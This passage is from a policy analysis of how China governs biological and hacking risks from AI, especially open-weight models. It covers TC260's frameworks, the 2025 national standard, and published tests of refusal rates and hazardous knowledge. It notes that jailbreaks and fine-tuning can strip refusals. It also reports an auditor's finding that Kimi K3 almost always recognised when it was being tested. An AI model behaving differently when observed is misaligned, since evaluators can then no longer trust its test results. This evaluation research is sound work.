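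The largest structural change in Framework 2.0 is a method of grading risk. Framework 1.0 had called for classifying AI systems but did not explain how. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists three factors for assessing risk: the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Assessors use these to grade the risk as low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. TC260 wants sector regulators to adapt the method to their own fields.

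The method suits a hospital or bank that knows what its system is for and how many people will use it. A developer about to publish weights can estimate how capable the model is, but doesn't know how it will be used or by how many people, because others will decide that after release. A small number of users is also poor evidence of safety from a biological attack, since one capable group could be enough to carry one out.

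| Subject | Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Framework 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about weapons | AI lowers the skill that non-experts need | Training data and retrieval tools could give terrorists weapons knowledge |
| Measures against weapons misuse | Exclude sensitive training data, limit services, trace end use | Measures include excluding sensitive training data |
| Warning about open models | Flaws pass on when developers reuse a model; open source not named | Flaws spread through open models, and criminals can more easily train malicious ones |
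| Measures for open models | None specific to them | Strengthen assessment of how flaws spread |
| Method of grading risk | None | Three factors, five levels |
| Guidelines arranged by | Role: developer, provider or user | Stage in the life of the system |
| Legal force | None | None |

### Whether the two warnings meet

Framework 1.0 has no clause telling developers to assess a model's biological capability before publishing its weights, or to delay or withhold publication. Sheehan and Singer, who examined how Framework 2.0 treats both weapons and open models, report no such clause in it, and none appears in the summaries by SESEC and Geopolitechs. An instruction to withhold weights would have stood out, so it is unlikely that all of these sources would have omitted it.

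TC260 warned that criminals can retrain open models for malicious purposes and that models can supply knowledge about biological weapons. Together, these warnings imply that a criminal could retrain an open model to help with a biological weapon. A company that took both seriously might decide to test for this, but TC260 did not make the connection explicit or advise companies on what to test or what results should worry them.

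The call to assess flaws in open models could cover part of the problem if regulators read "security flaws" broadly. Refusals that a user can easily remove are arguably a flaw. Knowledge of virology is harder to classify as one, because a model that explains virology well is working as its developer intended. A test of biological capability would have to measure what information the model can provide and what tasks it can perform, even if it has no flaws.

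The data measure could reduce the danger without limiting release. A developer would remove the most dangerous material from the training data, then train and publish the model. This would suit a government that wants open models and worries about weapons, and research on training data gives the approach some support. However, TC260 does not define "sensitive", and much of what could help an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines. Strict filtering could weaken models for the biological research that the State Council wants AI to speed up.

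Users can also restore knowledge that a developer filtered out of the training data. Someone who downloads a model can connect it to any collection of scientific papers or train it further on them, whereas the operator of a hosted service decides which documents its retrieval software can search. TC260 identified retrieval as a danger in Framework 2.0, but filtering training data does not address it. Developers also can't know whether the filtering worked unless they test the model after training.

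Some Chinese scholars have come closer to connecting open release with weapons misuse. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, summarises an essay by Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University. Xiao warns that AI makes it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials, especially when someone has fine-tuned a model to remove its safeguards. In another essay, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed giving the State Council explicit legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. This is an academic proposal concerned with superintelligent systems, but it goes well beyond anything in TC260's frameworks.

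### The 2025 national standard

Companies preparing a chatbot for approval have more reason to study China's national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI services than to study either Framework. The standard grew out of TC260's February 2024 document. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. It is only recommended, but the agencies wrote it to support registration, testing and evaluation.

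It applies to "service providers", which it defines as organisations or people that offer generative AI services through interactive interfaces, programming interfaces and similar means. It mainly targets services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A company that runs a public chatbot plainly qualifies as a service provider, but it is not obvious that one that only uploads model weights does.

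The standard lists 31 safety risks in five groups:

- Eight concern "socialist core values", including subversion of the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information.
- Nine are forms of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, belief, sex or age.
- Five are commercial violations, including infringement of intellectual property and disclosure of trade secrets.
- Seven concern other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy.
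- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in services with higher safety needs, such as medical information.

The standard does not mention biology or weapons of any kind. A tester could classify a question about growing a pathogen under the promotion of terrorism, harm to national security, danger to people's health or content that other laws prohibit. But the standard contains no instruction to do so, and a company could meet every requirement without asking its model about biological weapons.

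For the tests, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it every month. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks about values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. The provider also builds a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, to catch models that avoid sensitive subjects altogether.

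| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Answers free of all 31 risks, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% |
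| Acceptable training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% |
| Acceptable training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% |

These pass marks would be a poor defence against biological misuse even if a company added questions about it. Suppose it included 20 questions about pathogens in a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. The model could give a dangerous answer to all ten and still pass, because the standard allows 100 unacceptable answers. An overall pass mark makes sense for insults or factual mistakes, where each bad answer does limited harm. For weapons, an assessor would need a separate result for the subject and some measure of how useful the answers were.

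The training-data rules have a similar gap. Providers must filter out "illegal and unhealthy information", which mainly means material that contains any of the first 29 risks. They must also reject a source if more than 5% of it is such information. An ordinary virology paper contains none of these risks on its face. The rules therefore don't implement Framework 1.0's instruction to exclude sensitive data about biological weapons, although TC260 was responsible for both documents.

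The standard uses the word "open-source" for datasets and software. Providers must respect the licences of open datasets and check open frameworks for vulnerabilities. They must also look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger. The standard does not mention publishing weights.

A section on models that run on a user's own device comes closest to the subject. The user must first activate the service through an official channel. The device needs a security module that checks the model's output against a list of keywords and keeps logs, and the provider must fix flaws promptly, for example with patches. These measures depend on software that the provider controls, which model weights released on their own lack.

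The sentence about biological and chemical weapons disappeared early in the drafting. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a draft that TC260 published for comment in May 2024, replaced the section containing that sentence with a new overview about cybersecurity, data security and personal information. TC260 had not lost interest in the subject, since it gave a fuller warning about weapons in Framework 1.0 four months later. The drafters may have wanted to keep only requirements that an assessor could check, but they published no explanation.

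The May draft and the final standard also omit a requirement that affected open models more directly. Under the February 2024 document, a company that built its service on someone else's foundation model had to use one that the developer had registered with the authorities. This would have discouraged Chinese companies from building public services on unregistered models they had downloaded, including foreign ones, but it would not have stopped anyone from publishing a model.

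The final text lists 41 drafting organisations, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company, MiniMax and 01.AI. Most of the others are technology companies, universities and institutes for cybersecurity or standards. None is a public health agency or biosecurity institute. That helps explain why none of the standard's 31 risks concerns pathogens, although the drafters could presumably have consulted biologists at the listed universities. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

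### Other standards and official testing

In January 2025, soon after Framework 1.0, TC260 released a draft "AI Safety Standards System", which mapped the existing and future standards needed to put the Framework into practice. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that technical standards plans from early 2025 included frontier risks, the dangers that come with the most capable models. Their inclusion shows that the committee considered these risks worth working on, but the plans do not set requirements for developers.

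The documents that followed in 2025 were more general. On 22 September, TC260 released practice guidelines for classifying and responding to AI security incidents. *AI Safety in China #23* points out that they do not explicitly address frontier risks. On 25 September, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grading. If that standard follows Framework 2.0, it will classify applications of AI, so it would be hard to use for judging a model before anyone has applied it.

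Outside biology, official testers have examined whether open models can be misused to write attack code. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report on AI safety. According to Concordia AI, it included tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without changes. The academy rated two models high risk and nine medium risk.

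These tests show that a government-linked institute can measure how much an open model helps a novice attacker, and that it was willing to publish results about leading Chinese companies, but it did not do the same for biology. Concordia AI was surprised that the report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, because the academy's president had publicly stressed their importance. The academy observed that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with China's laws, policies and values. The national standard also focuses on compliance.

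### How much the frameworks reveal about policy

In an October 2025 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer ask whether TC260 wrote Framework 2.0 mainly for foreigners or for people in China. The warnings about weapons would be better evidence of what officials believe and may do if the framework was written for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies, because a framework with a diplomatic purpose might include them to reassure other governments.

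Some features of the framework suggest a foreign audience. TC260 published an official English translation of each edition and described the first as a way to carry out a Chinese diplomatic initiative on AI governance. Framework 2.0 also calls for countries to share information about AI threats.

Sheehan and Singer find the evidence for a domestic audience stronger. The CAC released Framework 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event, and China presented a different AI initiative at the United Nations General Assembly the following week. Framework 1.0 had also led to practical work in China, including standards for labelling AI-generated content that were in force by the time Sheehan and Singer wrote.

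The labelling example supports their view that TC260's frameworks can lead to rules, but it is weaker evidence of which warnings will do so, because labelling serves the CAC's long-standing interest in online content. By the end of 2025, TC260 had not turned its warnings about weapons or open models into published requirements. The 2025 national standard, released seven months after Framework 1.0, was an obvious place to address weapons but did not mention them, which suggests that the Framework's warnings do not reliably make it into the standards.

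The order of priorities is also unclear. Framework 2.0 covers nearly 30 risks, from terrorism to the demand for electricity and water. Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the main concern of China's binding AI rules. They also judge that China gives more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in both practice and rhetoric. A limit on publishing weights would act on a technical committee's warning but conflict with a policy that the State Council had endorsed a month earlier.

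Experts with official connections have attached more importance to the new material. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who helped draft the February 2024 document, called the attention to extreme risks, including AI-made weapons of mass destruction, one of the most important updates. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called Framework 2.0 a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. The CAC was unlikely to publish a hostile review, but the commentary it chose to publish included humanity's long-term survival among the Framework's aims.

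In Geopolitechs's more cautious reading, the CAC did not hurry to issue further binding rules after its 2023 rules on generative AI, and used TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence over the subject. On that view, a warning in the Framework may as easily be a substitute for regulation as a first step towards it. The yearly updates continued with Framework 3.0 in September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

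The World Internet Conference in November 2025 showed a similar gap between experts and political leaders. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed to a report from the conference, which the CAC organises. They proposed joint restrictions on using AI in fields related to weapons of mass destruction, and emergency procedures that could include halting a model's deployment. Yet the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. Concordia AI concluded that experts, and not yet the top leadership, were driving the discussion of extreme risks.

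### The arms control white paper, November 2025

On 27 November 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control, which carries more political authority than a TC260 technical document. The government wrote that risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals were becoming "increasingly prominent". It also mentioned a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the international ban on those weapons. Concordia AI believes the white paper was the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight this danger.

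The white paper also has sections on biological, nuclear and cyber issues, but none mentions risks AI might create. In a passage on military AI, the government calls for human control of weapon systems and for measures to "mitigate proliferation risks". The wording is too general to show that the government had in mind pathogens or models that anyone can download.

The document leaves out AI-made biological weapons, though it was an obvious place to discuss them and TC260 had done so in Framework 2.0 only two months earlier. Concordia AI suggests this may be because the document was meant to draw attention to China's part in the chemical weapons workshop. Other Chinese government bodies had already raised the biological and nuclear dangers of AI, so the omission probably doesn't mean that officials had dismissed them.

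## What tests found about biological risk in Chinese open models, 2025 and 2026

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology left biology out of its tests of open models, but other groups in China and abroad covered it. They found that the leading Chinese open models contain about as much knowledge of hazardous biology as their American rivals and refuse fewer dangerous requests. None of these groups gave people a Chinese model and measured whether it helped with laboratory work.

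Nearly all the evidence on Chinese models comes from tests of knowledge and refusal, which need only a computer. Testers measure knowledge by asking the model questions with known answers, and refusal by sending it dangerous requests and counting how many it declines. Measuring practical help requires an uplift study with human participants.

### What the models know

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the most detailed results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It tested 18 models up to 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese open-weight models, two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba. The other ten came from American companies and France's Mistral, and five of them were closed.

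The laboratory measured the models' knowledge with 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a public test called WMDP-Biology. The test is a proxy measure of knowledge useful to a weapons maker, and its designers removed the most sensitive material before publishing it. The table gives percentage scores for some of the models, with step-by-step reasoning switched on where it was optional.

| Model | Knowledge questions correct | Openly harmful questions refused | Subtler requests refused | Protocol errors found | Protocol questions correct |
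|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 60.5 | – | – | 38.4 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 84.4 | 54.9 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 86.3 | 84.5 | 50.4 | 20.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.4 | 35.7 | 19.0 | 18.9 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.5 | 64.0 | 12.9 | 8.9 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.1 | 100 | 57.4 | 12.0 | 45.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 79.4 | 66.3 | 18.0 | 14.7 | 47.2 |
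| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.1 | 89.9 | 95.6 | 30.3 | 73.2 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 87.7 | 100 | 74.8 | 45.1 | 64.8 |

Every model beat the experts on the knowledge questions, even a Qwen model small enough to run on a good home computer. This comparison slightly overstates the models' advantage, because the expert score comes from only two people, who answered without looking anything up. The small gap between the models is a more useful finding. R1 scored within 1.4 percentage points of the best closed model, so on this measure an attacker would have gained almost nothing by choosing the closed American model instead.

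The gap between Chinese and American models was still small a year later, at least in general science. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, gave models graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90.4%, compared with 90.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The questions were not about weapons, and CAISI published no score for hazardous biological knowledge.

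### How often they refuse

The Shanghai laboratory also sent each model 297 openly harmful questions and 600 requests that take more scientific knowledge to recognise as dangerous. Most models did much worse on the second set. DeepSeek V3 refused about one in eight of those requests. R1 refused half, more than any of the Alibaba models but far fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Some models from outside China also had low refusal rates. Mistral's model refused only 18% of the subtler requests, and Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 42% of the openly harmful ones. A model's refusal rate can also change when reasoning is switched on. Qwen3 32B refused 79% of the openly harmful questions without reasoning and 36% with it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more of the subtler requests when it reasoned first.

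Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* covers models from 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. Of these models, 40% refused more than four-fifths of the openly harmful questions, and 35% refused fewer than half. Only 15% refused more than four-fifths of the subtler questions. The highest score recorded on Concordia AI's index of biological risk had risen 38% in a year. Scores for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models rose and then fell, while scores for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. Scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout.

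These results agree with the Shanghai laboratory's, but they are not fully independent. The two organisations wrote the risk framework behind the Shanghai tests together, and they used several of the same public question sets. If those questions measure danger poorly, both sets of results have the same fault. In May, Concordia AI announced its report for the first quarter of 2026 with the headline that safeguards against misuse had improved. Misuse here includes cyberattacks and chemical weapons as well as biology.

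CAISI wrote its own biological questions and kept them private so developers could not train their models on them. In July 2026 it found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, including DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.2 still answered them much more often than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI scored only whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were right, so a confident but useless answer would have counted against a model as much as a correct one.

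The nonprofit SaferAI got a starker result, with GLM-5.2 refusing none of its dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The two findings are probably compatible. In CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests with a plainly malicious purpose but never refused to build an attack when the job looked like ordinary technical work. Dual-use biology tasks also look like ordinary work, since a vaccine researcher might ask for the same thing. If this explains the difference, the model's refusals depend heavily on how a request looks, and a careful attacker would not state the purpose.

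### Refusals away from the developer's servers

In its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It rated R1 higher when combined with the risk-control system on DeepSeek's own servers, and it acknowledged that further training could weaken the model's protections. The evaluation covered harmful content in general and was not a study of biological weapons.

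CAISI tested the Chinese models without any such system. It downloaded their weights and ran them on its own machines, as any user could, but reached the American models through their developers' services with the usual filters on. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker can get from each model. Because some of the American models' advantage may come from the filters, the results are a poor measure of how well each company trained its model to refuse. CAISI cautions that Z.ai's hosted service might have given different results.

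Tests run through a hosted service can understate a model's risk, because the host's filters may block answers that a downloaded copy would give. Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and warned that some of the model's refusal and knowledge scores partly reflected such filters. It also found that K3 almost always recognised when it was being tested, so its refusals in tests are a less reliable guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

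CAISI tested refusals only in models that had not been retrained, and tried to get round them only with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 resisted these moderately well, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But CAISI notes that people can remove refusals from open models by other means, so an attacker could get at least as much help as its results show.

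The Shanghai laboratory sets a "yellow line", a level at which a developer should strengthen safeguards. Its safety score for hazardous knowledge is the average of four numbers: the error rates on the knowledge questions and on a test of predicting whether proteins are toxic, and the refusal rates on the two sets of dangerous requests. A model that scores below 55% has crossed the line. In the published results, R1 scored about 40% and o4-mini scored 49%. If a user removed all of R1's refusals, its score under the same formula would fall to about 6%. Most of an open model's score can therefore depend on refusals, which its users can remove.

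### Help with laboratory work

The laboratory came closest to measuring practical help with two tests of troubleshooting. In one, the model had to find a mistake deliberately planted in a written laboratory protocol. In the other, it had to choose the best fix for a failed experiment from a list. R1 came within about two points of the experts on the second test. On the first, where it had no list to choose from, it found only about half as many errors as the experts. Two closed American models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the experts at finding errors, and no Chinese model came close.

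The lower of R1's two scores is probably the better guide, since a real attacker would not be given four possible answers that include the right one. The laboratory set a second warning line for troubleshooting, at the experts' average error rate, and none of the 18 models crossed it. The laboratory thought some might have crossed it if the testers had tried harder to get the models' best performance.

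A model that troubleshoots very well on paper may still not help a novice in the lab, who has to notice what went wrong, describe it accurately, recognise bad advice and carry out good advice by hand. Knowledge tests don't measure any of these skills. The Shanghai AI Laboratory cites earlier work in which GPT-4 answered 60% to 75% of the WMDP questions correctly, while early uplift studies found no significant benefit from several models. Those models are now very old, but the results still show that a model can beat the experts' score on such questions without measurably helping its users.

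SecureBio, a biosecurity group, has a virology test that AI developers widely use, yet its *2025 in Review* calls the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question. The Shanghai laboratory had no access to the virology test, so it could not report the Chinese models' scores on it.

The scores could also understate the danger because the laboratory gave the models no outside tools, even though some of its questions were written for models that can search databases. Hanna Foerster, a computer security researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on its own. This applies to biology too, since a model that can look up a sequence, run a program and check the result may be far more useful than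 one that answers from memory.

### Tests that covered only hacking

The best-known government assessment of a Chinese model in 2026 contains nothing about biology. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights in late July, and published the results on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on a test of building software exploits, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

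The two institutes concluded that K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking. This doesn't show that it is also behind in biology, which requires different knowledge and presents different obstacles. They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but that doesn't show whether it would refuse biological requests.

Other official tests were similarly narrow. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026 to measure how far open models trailed closed ones at hacking. CAISI scored the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software, general science and mathematics. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August, also citing concern about the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

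| Tester | Date | Chinese models | Hazardous biological knowledge or skill | Refusal of biological requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2025 | DeepSeek V3 and R1, six Alibaba models | Yes | Yes |
| Concordia AI | Third quarter of 2025 | Several families, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Hunyuan | Yes | Yes |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 | No, general science only | Yes |
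| SaferAI, reported by The Next Web | 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Yes | Yes |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | No | No |
| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | No | No |

Politics and slow decisions explain some of the gaps. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months because leaders at the Commerce Department could not decide what to do with them. The official calls American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic", though two governments published the results of the K3 assessment within days.

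### Biological design tools

None of these evaluations tested a biological design tool from a Chinese developer. The Shanghai laboratory left out two related subjects, general models that operate such tools and large models trained on biological data, because it had no standard tests for them, though it described both as potentially high-impact. The worldwide survey of safeguards on biological AI tools does not give a rate for Chinese tools.

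There is also no good public evidence on whether Chinese developers kept hazardous sequences out of their training data. This matters more than refusals for design tools, because many of them take one sequence as input and return another, with no conversation in which to refuse. TC260 has recommended that developers exclude sensitive data about biological weapons, but this is weak evidence that they did so.

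General models could make this gap more serious. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, reports experts' concern that advanced general models could substantially lower the barriers to using advanced biological capabilities. A Chinese open model could help someone operate a biological tool from any country, so testing the model and the tool separately could miss what they can do together.

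### How much danger open release adds

*Red Lines*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists biological weapons development among its concerns about Chinese AI and names open release as one way the risks spread. The test results support part of this. Chinese open models have relevant biological knowledge, refuse less than the best closed models and run on machines that nobody monitors.

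In September 2026 Anthropic described misuse of its services that could support the development of biological weapons, and Google reported a user who had tried to produce a guide to making one. *Trump-Xi Summit*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that Anthropic's safeguards did not block everything. But both companies could detect misuse because they could monitor activity on their own servers. *The Open-Weight Problem* points out that there is typically no way to know what someone does with a model they run locally. The lack of similar reports about Chinese open models is therefore not reassuring.

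Chinese models still lag behind the best closed ones. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and hacking tasks, and CAISI judged its general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A lag of this size is weak protection, because the danger depends on what a model can do, even if better models exist. By July 2025, OpenAI had already classed one of its products as "High" in biological and chemical capability, and Anthropic had added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, partly as a precaution. If GLM-5.2 matches a model from December 2025, it is probably past the point at which these two companies decided they needed extra protection. However, general ability is an imperfect guide to ability in biology, and a direct test could prove this wrong.

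The lag also matters less when the better models are closed. In 2025, an attacker who wanted an open model could choose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which scored about as well as R1 on hazardous knowledge, so a new Chinese release added little to what they could already download. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in the world, according to CAISI. Its release therefore gave people who wanted to avoid monitoring by a company a more capable model than they could get before.

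The better argument for calm is that information may not be the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of an older US government study of open models, makes the same point. No model supplies laboratory equipment, and how far one can supply the expertise is disputed. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments overestimate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

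The example shows that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult technical work without the expected background. It is less convincing about biology, because making an explosive and growing a pathogen require different skills and fail in different ways. Brent and McKelvey make a stronger case that nobody should treat laboratory skill as a dependable barrier without measuring it. For Chinese open models, measuring it would require an uplift study using a current model with its refusals removed and the tools a real user would have. Methods for such studies are still developing, and NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, is taking comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift until 22 February 2027.

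## Support for open models and warnings about them in 2026

By the summer of 2026, Chinese companies were releasing open models that rivalled the best American ones at some tasks, and researchers were asking how long Beijing would let them. Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source in July, although observers had been predicting a crackdown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. On the same day, the national planning agency published a plan to promote open source abroad. In September TC260 explained more clearly than before why open models are hard to make safe.

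### The summer debate over restrictions

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 prompted much of the debate. It was the first language model from China to rank among the top three in the world on leading benchmarks, according to Shen (2026) in the *South China Morning Post* article *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*. Users praised it as the first Chinese open model reliable enough for everyday programming.

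In the same article, Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, argued that China "may make the same calculation as the US". He was referring to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April and at first gave only to selected American organisations. Mythos could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and some warned that it could also make biological weapons easier to develop. Witzke thought that as open models came closer to posing the same cyber and biological risks, Chinese officials might judge them too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

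The American precedent is less clear than this suggests. Anthropic, not the US government, first decided to restrict Mythos. It later offered the public a less capable version, but the government still made what Webster calls a "somewhat confused" effort to control access. Such partial restrictions also depend on a company hosting its own model, so Chinese officials who shared the American view of the danger would have fewer ways to act on it.

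Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July made the question of whether to limit open models more pressing. Within a day, K3 replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a screen. It was the first Chinese model to lead that leaderboard. The result does not indicate K3's ability in biology, but it does show how quickly Chinese developers were catching up. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) argued that an emphasis on open models had so far suited both Beijing and the AI industry, but that limits might now be necessary.

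In August CISS, a centre for international security at Tsinghua University, published *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a discussion of K3 and AI safety. The centre asked how far open models can be considered global public goods. The Chinese government had called AI an international public good in its 2025 Action Plan, so the centre was treating a position close to official doctrine as an open question.

Webster gives the fullest account of what might change Beijing's position. He argues that the government has embraced open models while giving equal weight to security, and has not yet decided how to balance the two.

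He doubts that fear of dissent will lead to restrictions. People in China must pass identity checks to get online and reach a large audience, and the authorities watch the main platforms closely. Developers also train some political censorship into the weights. An opponent of the Party who ran an uncensored model at home would still have to spread its output through state-monitored channels.

Webster considers cyberattacks a more plausible trigger. A capable open model could help criminals or foreign governments attack Chinese systems, and a disaster traced to a Chinese model would damage the country's reputation, which he compares to the recriminations China faced over Covid. But Chinese systems were already vulnerable to skilled attackers, and attackers need more than a model. Anthropic found so many flaws using Mythos partly because it had expert staff and a lot of computing power. Webster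 therefore expects officials to consider who could use a model and with what resources, as well as its benchmark scores.

Biology is the third danger he considers. Using a language model to develop a new pathogen, even as a laboratory proof of concept, "could capture leaders' imaginations and motivate new controls". Officials might then stop companies from releasing the most advanced models, or they might decide it was enough to keep key information out of training data and teach models to refuse dangerous requests, although better refusals would do little to make downloaded models safer.

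Webster's last argument is that officials might feel able to wait because the leading Chinese open models are, by the consensus in Silicon Valley, roughly six months behind the leading American ones. Several Chinese experts told him that the Americans would therefore probably meet any extraordinary danger first, giving Beijing time to block the next open release or require changes to it.

That reasoning is weaker for biology than for some other risks. The most capable American models run mainly as hosted services, with filters and monitoring. If those safeguards work, a model with dangerous biological abilities may cause no incident for China to learn from. An open Chinese model with the same abilities could appear six months later without those safeguards. Beijing could still learn from American test results, but only if companies published them in time and Chinese officials considered the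 scores enough reason to act.

Companies may also stop releasing models without being ordered to by the state. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series only through its own API. Webster thinks the reason was most likely commercial, because Alibaba has a large cloud business. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba resumed releasing the weights of its "Max" models and sought a share of the revenue that other hosts earn from them. Safety became an explicit reason for withholding weights in December, when DeepSeek set safety conditions for releasing those of its future models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

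### What officials' inaction reveals

Webster's inference that officials saw no unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 is probably right, but whether a risk is acceptable depends on the benefits expected in return. Officials who expected large economic and diplomatic benefits from open models could have thought K3 fairly dangerous and still let Moonshot publish it. If those benefits shrank, officials could find the risk of a later model unacceptable even if that model were no more dangerous than K3.

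The inference also depends on what officials knew. They had time to object to K3, because Moonshot launched it in mid-July and released the weights later that month, after British and American testers examined its hacking ability. But no Chinese agency has published a biological test of K3. If nobody in the government asked for such a test, the decision to allow the release is not evidence of how officials judged the biological danger.

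Private government requests to keep a model closed would be hard to detect, because the company would probably give a commercial explanation or none at all. Webster's commercial explanation for Qwen 3.6 is plausible, especially since Alibaba later returned to open release, and there is no evidence that the state intervened. Still, if officials have made such requests, the government is less permissive than the number of open releases suggests.

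The three releases do not amount to three separate judgements about safety, because once Beijing had allowed the release of one leading model and gained prestige from it, blocking a slightly better one would have required an explanation. Blocking K3 would have been especially awkward because Moonshot launched it the day before Xi praised open source in Shanghai, where the company was exhibiting the model, and released the weights soon afterwards. Officials would have needed strong evidence of danger to stop the release in those weeks.

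Webster himself questions why people treat the lack of a crackdown as a puzzle. American scholars spent decades asking why China had not become a democracy as it grew richer, and he suspects that some analysts are now similarly waiting for a ban on open models. His warning is useful because people who expect a ban often assume that Chinese leaders think about AI as Western safety researchers do. The documents of 2026 are better evidence of those leaders' views.

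### Xi Jinping's speech of 17 July

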